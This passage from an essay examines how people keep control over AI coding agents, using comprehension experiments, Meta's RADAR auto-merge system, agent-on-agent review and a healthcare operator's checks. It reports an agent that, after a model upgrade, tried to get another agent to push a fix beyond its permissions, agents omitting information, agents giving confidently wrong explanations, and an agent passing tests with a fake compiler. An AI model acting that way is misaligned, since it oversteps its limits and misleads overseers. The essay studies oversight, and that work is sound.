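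Agents make strict enforcement more practical because they can easily write custom linters and work under rules that Lopopolo thinks people might find pedantic. But setting up the system takes a lot of work. OpenAI's team spent five months on theirs, starting from an empty repository, and Böckeler suspects that many older programs are too irregular for such a system to be worth the effort.

Consistent enforcement also applies a bad rule everywhere. As *ArchGuard-APR* acknowledges, its checker can show that code conforms to an architecture but not that the architecture is right. Suppose the shop decides to give regular customers a discount. The pricing function needs to know who is a regular customer, but the architecture bars it from reading customer records. An agent could satisfy the linter by having the checkout page send the customer's whole record with every order, which would defeat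 the purpose of the rule. The shop's architect might prefer to send a single yes-or-no value or to change the rule, but they would have to understand the code well enough to notice that there is a decision to make.

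## Do people understand delegated code well enough to correct it?

The shop's architect must know the program well enough to notice that the checkout page sends whole customer records before they can object to it. Programmers used to learn this kind of thing by writing the code. Two arguments from the 1980s, one about programmers and one about factory operators, help predict what happens when people stop doing the work themselves.

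### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers gain from it, which he called a theory. People who have this theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, justify why the code is the way it is, and see how best to change it. Naur ranked the theory above the code, the documentation and the specification because none of them can fully express it.

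His main example is a compiler that a new group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and the original group's advice, but in several major cases they still proposed patches that would have ruined the simplicity of the design. The original programmers spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other people later took over the extended compiler without this advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

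Naur points out that several changes to a program may all produce the right behaviour, while only some fit its design. A person who checks only the behaviour can't tell which ones fit.

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory "remains in active control". It dies when that team breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. A program that agents wrote and nobody has studied would be dead from the start, unless an agent can hold the theory. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

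Naur had seen or heard about only a few cases, too few to support his conclusion of "strictly impossible." In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics replies that code conveys part of its theory. Language models are unusually good at following the traces of that theory, according to codepoetics, but tend to extend programs in odd ways because they lack the theory itself. That judgement may already be out of date. Even if an agent has the theory of a program, though, the people responsible for the program may not. Agents also make it much easier to follow Naur's advice and start again, but the people would understand the new version no better than the old one.

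### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

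They also need to know what the system has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. An engineer who gets a call at night about a failure in agent-written software is in much the same position.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People who approve an agent's changes one after another could easily do the same, approving each change without noticing what it does.

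Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Software teams may be at a similar stage, because many of the people who now supervise agents learned to program without them. Such a team's skill at fixing its agents' mistakes today is weak evidence of how well its successors will do.

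Software has one advantage over an aircraft because a team can often restore the previous version within minutes. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. But restoring the old code doesn't repair data the faulty version changed or refund customers it overcharged.

### Fifty-four students and a board game

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand their own program after an agent has written much of it. They had 54 computer-science students build zic-zac-zoe, a web game like tic-tac-toe, except that the board is five by five and players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

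Each student received one of two assistants at random, both using GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets.

The students had 50 minutes. They then answered 12 unannounced questions about their code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. After that, they had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this last task.

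People who used the agent built the original game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a large effect.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
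| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the question about two snippets, so the agent's users could barely recognise their own code. That isn't very worrying by itself, because someone overseeing a real program can open the file. Their difficulty explaining what a piece of code was for is more worrying, because they had that code in front of them. They were about as good as the chatbot's users at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how the website behaves.

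When the students extended the game, the agent's users scored only about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). They had started from better programs, so most of their lead had disappeared. A statistical model divides the agent's effect on the extension score into three parts:

0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (weaker understanding) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

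By this estimate, the better starting code added about 18 points and the weaker understanding subtracted about 20. These figures are less certain than the gap in comprehension because the experiment randomly assigned the assistants but couldn't randomly assign understanding.

Students' comprehension also varied with how they reviewed the agent's changes. Those who accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt averaged 62% on the questions, while those who accepted them file by file averaged 78%, still below the average chatbot user. But the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming test (71% against 60%), so careful review may partly be a sign of skill.

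Students who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%, and those who rephrased them in technical terms averaged 74%. The two groups had scored nearly the same on the earlier test. They were small and overlapped, since 25 students pasted requirements at some point.

When students used the agent, those who knew little about web programming submitted programs about as accurate as those from students who knew a lot, but they understood their own programs less well. A manager who sees only the finished program therefore can't tell whether the person who submitted it could repair it.

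### Experiments with working programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, as they learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help. People who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research.

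The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median person without AI ran into three errors while working on the tasks, compared with one for the median person with AI. So people without AI got more practice diagnosing problems, which is close to Bainbridge's point about operators. People with AI also weren't significantly faster.

Quiz scores seemed to depend largely on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so we can't conclude that asking questions caused the better scores.

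The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). That is fair, but people who oversee agents often have to learn something new. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, found that Codex tended to use a library they hadn't specified.

Finding faults in code is closer to oversight than taking a quiz about it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could do this. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. An experimenter then planted errors in both methods, for example by changing a plus to a minus, for the participant to find. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20%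 faster.

These differences are modest for such a small group. The clearer result is that people who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. It is therefore still uncertain how much understanding people lose on average, and the loss probably depends considerably on how they work.

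In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot's agent to add features to an unfamiliar web application. For eight of them, test results matched how well they understood the solution. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while the other passed few tests but explained it well. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work tended to spend the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but relying on an agent's checks could naturally lead people to do less of their own checking.

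People may also feel that delegated code isn't theirs. In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students who worked without AI. A weaker sense of ownership could make it harder to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which depends on somebody accepting responsibility.

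### A model of the system or of its lines?

These results are weak evidence that people can't oversee agents, mainly because remembering code is different from knowing that a system has gone wrong. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also built only a small game, whose main file was about 125 lines long, and they wouldn't be responsible for it afterwards. GPT-4.1 is far behind today's models. A current agent would leave people with fewer mistakes to correct, though it might also give them less reason to look at the code.

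People who favour delegation can argue that an overseer needs a model of the system rather than of each line of code. Similarly, Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building* says in its comments on Naur's essay that people who use a library don't need to know how its code works unless they maintain it. Bainbridge thought that when a computer makes decisions faster and better than a person can, the operator can judge only whether those decisions are broadly acceptable. Naur's idea of a theory is partly about how a program relates to the world, which a person could understand without remembering much of the code.

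Suppose the shop's pricing function calculates tax on the full price instead of the discounted price, and a customer complains about the total. Anyone who knows that the discount should be applied before tax can tell an agent to correct the function without reading its code.

Somebody then has to find out which past orders were wrong, whether the refund page makes the same mistake, and whether the shop has already sent the wrong figures to the tax office. These questions are harder, and answering them requires knowing how the parts of the system depend on one another, though not remembering the code itself. In interviews for *Beyond the Commit* (2026), developers with deep knowledge of the code felt that this knowledge helped them fix problems in live systems faster.

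An agent can probably trace such dependencies faster than a person can, and explain them when asked. But the person has to think to ask about the tax office, and then recognise a wrong answer. An agent that has misread the tax rule may well repeat the mistake when it explains its code. Agents can also leave out things that nobody asks about, as Sonnet and Opus did in Ghosh's experiment when they didn't have to write a final report.

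There is little evidence on whether explanations help people understand delegated code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, no better than those who pasted in requirements. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who asked about code they had just received did best. The results may differ because the students made general requests, such as asking for an explanation of the whole project, while the two developers asked follow-up questions to check their understanding. With so few people, the difference could also be chance.

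### Tools and practice

If people need a model of the system, software might help them keep one. *Vibe-GUIDE* describes an interface that puts a map of the program beside the chat with the agent. The map has about eight boxes, each for something the program does, and arrows that show how these parts work together. The interface highlights the parts the agent has just changed, and a person can click on a part for more detail.

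Sixteen developers used an agent to make three successive changes to a text-conversion program, and half of them had the map. They then answered questions about the program while they still had it open. The median score on the main questions was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Both scores are low for people who could look things up, but some had pasted each task into the chat and so had little need to understand the program.

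The map may have changed what people understood. Both groups earned 44 points on these questions. The group with the map earned 37 of its points for relationships between components and 7 for exact locations in the code. The group without it earned 27 and 17. Locations are easy to search for, so the developers with the map probably had the more useful knowledge, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

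The difference in speed was clearer. Developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

All eight developers who had the map acknowledged accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them. A language model draws the map, so if the model leaves out the link between the shop's prices and its tax records, a person who relies on the map will probably miss that link too.

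Other tools direct people's attention to particular lines. *Vibe-GUIDE* cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped people make faster and better-targeted edits. Highlighting code to which the model had assigned a low probability did not help.

Balepur and colleagues propose that when people paste in requirements, agents should nudge them to rephrase the requirements and review their code. They also want agents to write more readable code, because students understood their programs better when the main file had fewer lines and, surprisingly, a smaller share of comments. They haven't yet tested whether either change would improve understanding.

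Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if manual control was impossible. A software team could have each person regularly repair a component without an agent, or look for faults that a colleague has planted, much as Oertel and colleagues' participants did. The colleague should plant the faults in a copy of the program. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.

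Practice can't cover every failure, since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. This training takes time away from other work, and operators may need the most of it where the automation works best, because their ordinary work gives them the least practice there.

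## Where working developers keep control in practice

Regular practice takes time, and many software teams already struggle to check the code their agents produce. How they keep control depends partly on how much of that code they can still look at.

### More code than people can review

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in lines of code over one year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to agents. If both figures describe the same work, the average developer now gives colleagues about 3.1 times as much code to review (2.06 × 1.51). Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

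Meta is not unusual in this. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) reports that AI has increased the size of the median proposed change by 64%, based on data from DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey released in November 2026 by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

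The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if readers think human reviewers are overwhelmed. The 26% also leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident. And 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them work where both agents and people review the code, so an agent's review often adds to a person's instead of replacing it.

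The manual reviews may be shallow, though. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how much damage it could do. This casts doubt on the idea that people can leave the code to agents and keep control of the architecture, because most of these reviewers apparently can't tell when a change affects it.

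Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About half (48%) named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. A team that hasn't settled this would have trouble meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

Agents may not be the main reason that reviews have become less careful. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents, with 228 developers from projects without agents as a control group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The developers with agents also tested slightly more than before and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes, though agents may have written some of that text. The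 control group could have used AI tools that left no trace, so the comparison doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

### Before, during and after the agent's work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: instructions beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

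Some developers put a lot of work into the instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the project's instruction file "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, and one used an agent that another team had set up and could not choose its model.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan, and the developer splits the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the crucial lines to show the agent what to do. One developer had learned not to skip this stage because an agent left alone would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later in another part.

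Developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers who caught a mistake partway through found that correcting the agent often failed, and one preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

The developers had the most to say about reviewing code after agents had written it. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was also repetitive, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, so the developer had to read everything again.

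For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers at work for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI and forgetting that the code exists.

Eleven of the 13 developers were creating new features, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised an agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across all 13, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. In the survey, developers reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and none said that agents could replace human decisions.

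These developers controlled the plan, but nine of the 13 also carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Their work is therefore poor evidence that controlling the specification is enough, even though specifying the work was a large part of what they did.

The developers in these studies are also not typical. Huang and colleagues sent their survey to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and about 6% responded, so it mostly reached people who like these tools. Developers probably review code more carefully than usual when two researchers are watching. Both studies date from 2025, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may since have reduced the need to read every line, though they expect production software to keep needing human supervision. Neither study measured how many faults the developers missed. Interviews can show what developers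 do and why they think it works, but testing whether it works would require counting the faults that reached users.

In both studies, people checked code least when they knew least about it. All nine developers who reviewed every change were working within their expertise. The three who let the agent lead, and didn't necessarily read its code, were all on unfamiliar tasks. They still watched what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

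### Passing tests and other shortcuts

None of these developers could check everything, so they used shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said test results were easier to read than the code. Another argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted, they could treat the code as a black box and let an AI system regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

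That is close to the strongest version of the claim that specifications give people control, and the developer was careful to state the condition, which is very demanding. An agent can pass many tests without meeting the specification, as SpecBench's fake compiler did, and a busy developer may remember the shortcut but forget the condition.

Some developers also judged the agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it. Reading the plan is much quicker than reading code, but it doesn't show whether the agent did what it planned. Another developer in the same study estimated that agents' explanations of why they had done something were wrong about 10% of the time, but still sounded confident.

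A third shortcut was to skim function names or the agent's summary for anything odd. The last was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, sometimes after asking a second agent and getting a similar answer. How much the second answer helps depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but could be wrong nearly 10% of the time if they share the same blind spots. In that case, their agreement would make the developer more confident without making the answer much more likely to be right.

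Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems right, since most teams would otherwise face a growing queue. But the same shortcut can be sensible for a prototype and reckless for a payroll system, so somebody has to decide where each one is acceptable. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

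### Letting risk decide what people see

Some large companies now use automatic systems to decide which code changes need human review. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's system, RADAR. A machine-learning model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a problem such as a production incident. By default, an agent's change can skip human review only if it ranks among the safest 20%. The limit is 50% for kinds of task with a good record. It is only 5% for changes written by people, perhaps because many of the agents' changes are routine clean-ups, such as removing unused code.

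A language model then reads the change. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk, such as a bug or a security weakness. Further rules limit what agents can do even with approval:

- A kind of task loses its eligibility if it has caused any production incident in the past 60 days.
- Each kind of task has a daily limit on how many changes can merge this way.
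- Tasks with "test" in their name always go to a person, so that agents can't alter the testing system unsupervised.
- An approved change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reverted (undone) at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

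These figures sound like proof that the system reviews better than people do, but RADAR is supposed to pick the safe changes. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, and their incident rate relative to the flagged changes would be

(0.4 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.07

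So sorting alone could make one group's incident rate about a fourteenth of the other's, before any review. Adams and colleagues say their comparison isn't causal, because they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. The figures still show that Meta could merge hundreds of thousands of changes this way without an obvious disaster.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has a similar system. Its stated goal, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), is to spend the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of reverts or incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. It is hardly practical for people to monitor work like this live.

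*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the number of changes the team merged more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, although twice as many changes at a 40% lower rate would still mean about 20% more reverted changes. A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault. If a team understands its code less well each month, it may notice fewer of the less obvious faults, and its revert rate could fall even if its code has not improved.

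People at these companies still have considerable control, but they use it to set policy. They choose the risk limits, the excluded areas and the conditions under which an agent loses its privileges. Whether this control is enough depends on how good the risk score and the automatic reviewers are, since these now determine which changes a person sees.

### A healthcare platform and an operator who couldn't read its code

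Meta can at least have an expert review any change it is worried about. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case had no training in software engineering, so she had to control her platform without being able to read its code usefully. The platform handled scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

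At the start of each session, the main coding agent reread a rulebook and lists of current tasks and problems. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent's code then had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent reviewed the code without seeing the conversation that produced it, and the operator tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system until she approved it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, and no model saw the others' answers.

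She therefore kept control of the plans, the lasting rules and the releases. Agents could suggest lessons for later sessions, but only those she approved were stored. She also used the system's architecture and file permissions to keep the agents from reaching the live system's data. This last control was probably the most dependable, because the agents could not break it.

In staging, she could open a scheduling page and see whether it worked, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether a security audit had finished. To approve those, she relied on checks that were themselves software.

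The checks were fairly broad. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside references that nobody had consulted when building the checks, including well-known lists of security weaknesses and the US rules on protecting health data. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone without training, though the models that helped her may have learned from these public references. Coverage means only that a check addressed an item, so the result doesn't show that the platform was secure.

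Several of the checks turned out to be unreliable:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed |
| An audit | It stopped running and reported no failure |
| A summary report | It left out checks that returned no result |
| A monitor with automatic repair | It mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure, tried repeatedly to repair it, and disrupted operations |

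A summary report can easily overstate the pass rate by leaving out checks that return no result. Suppose a system has 50 checks, 40 of them return a result, and 38 pass. The report divides 38 by 40 and shows 95%. Dividing by the 50 checks that should have run gives 76%. If failing checks stop running, the reported figure goes up.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told Ferris and Bonilla. She had tests checked by recreating the failure each one was meant to catch. But a test that catches the failure when checked can still stop running a month later.

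This single case shows that a careful person can hold every formal power over a system and still be falsely reassured about it, but it can't show how common such problems are. There was no second platform for comparison, so nobody knows whether her workflow prevented faults or whether another untrained person could repeat it. She also helped create both the system and its controls, and may have described them too favourably.

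### Judging the checks

*The Work Behind Delegation* found that developers on Reddit also cope with the demands of supervision by handing some of it to other agents. Their other two main strategies were to put more effort into planning and to turn repeated advice into reusable rules.

A person who delegates a check doesn't have to inspect the code, but does have to judge the check. In Ferris and Bonilla's account, the operator needed to know what each check had observed, what its result could prove, and what would happen because of that result, but she didn't need to reconstruct each decision in the code.

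In practice, a chain of monitors checking other monitors can stop wherever a person can see the outcome directly. Otherwise, if a monitor needs a second one to confirm that it ran, the second presumably needs a third. The operator could restore last night's backup into a protected copy of the system and look for yesterday's appointments. She wouldn't need to read any code, and she would learn more from a successful restore than from any number of monitors that watch the steps in between.

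Some properties never become visible this way. Nobody can confirm by looking at a screen that no outsider can read a patient's notes. For these properties, a team can plant faults and see whether its checks catch them. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's security team does this. New reviewing agents can at first only post comments for people to approve, and the team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Once the team trusts an agent to approve changes, people review a sample of its approvals, weighted towards the risky ones.

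Sampling is worthwhile but easy to overrate. Suppose an automatic reviewer wrongly approves one change in 200, and people check 100 of its approvals at random. Even if they recognise every mistake they see, the chance that they find at least one is only

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Weighting the sample towards risky changes improves the odds, provided the risk score is right about which changes are risky.

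Shared blind spots, the objection to StrongDM's AI judge, can weaken these checks too. Clinton writes that Anthropic's narrowly focused reviewing agents "do not share biases and blindspots", which is probably too strong if they run on the same model. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge the risk in their case, where the builder and its regular reviewers were all Claude models. On 51 occasions, paddo, a developer who keeps a log of such reviews, had a different model review a change that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug 29 times. This is one person's log, and a second look by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, trying a second model takes little effort, and here it found a serious bug in more than half of the reviews.

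Even a well-tested check will sometimes be wrong, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures in its live systems. It can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't release a fix. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent asked a code-writing agent to push the fix, without being told to do so. A required human review stopped the request. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what an agent can access and do, including through other agents, and should not depend on its instructions.

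The monitor on the healthcare platform had too much authority for how little information it had. If it had been limited to sending the operator a message, its mistake would have taken a few minutes of her time.
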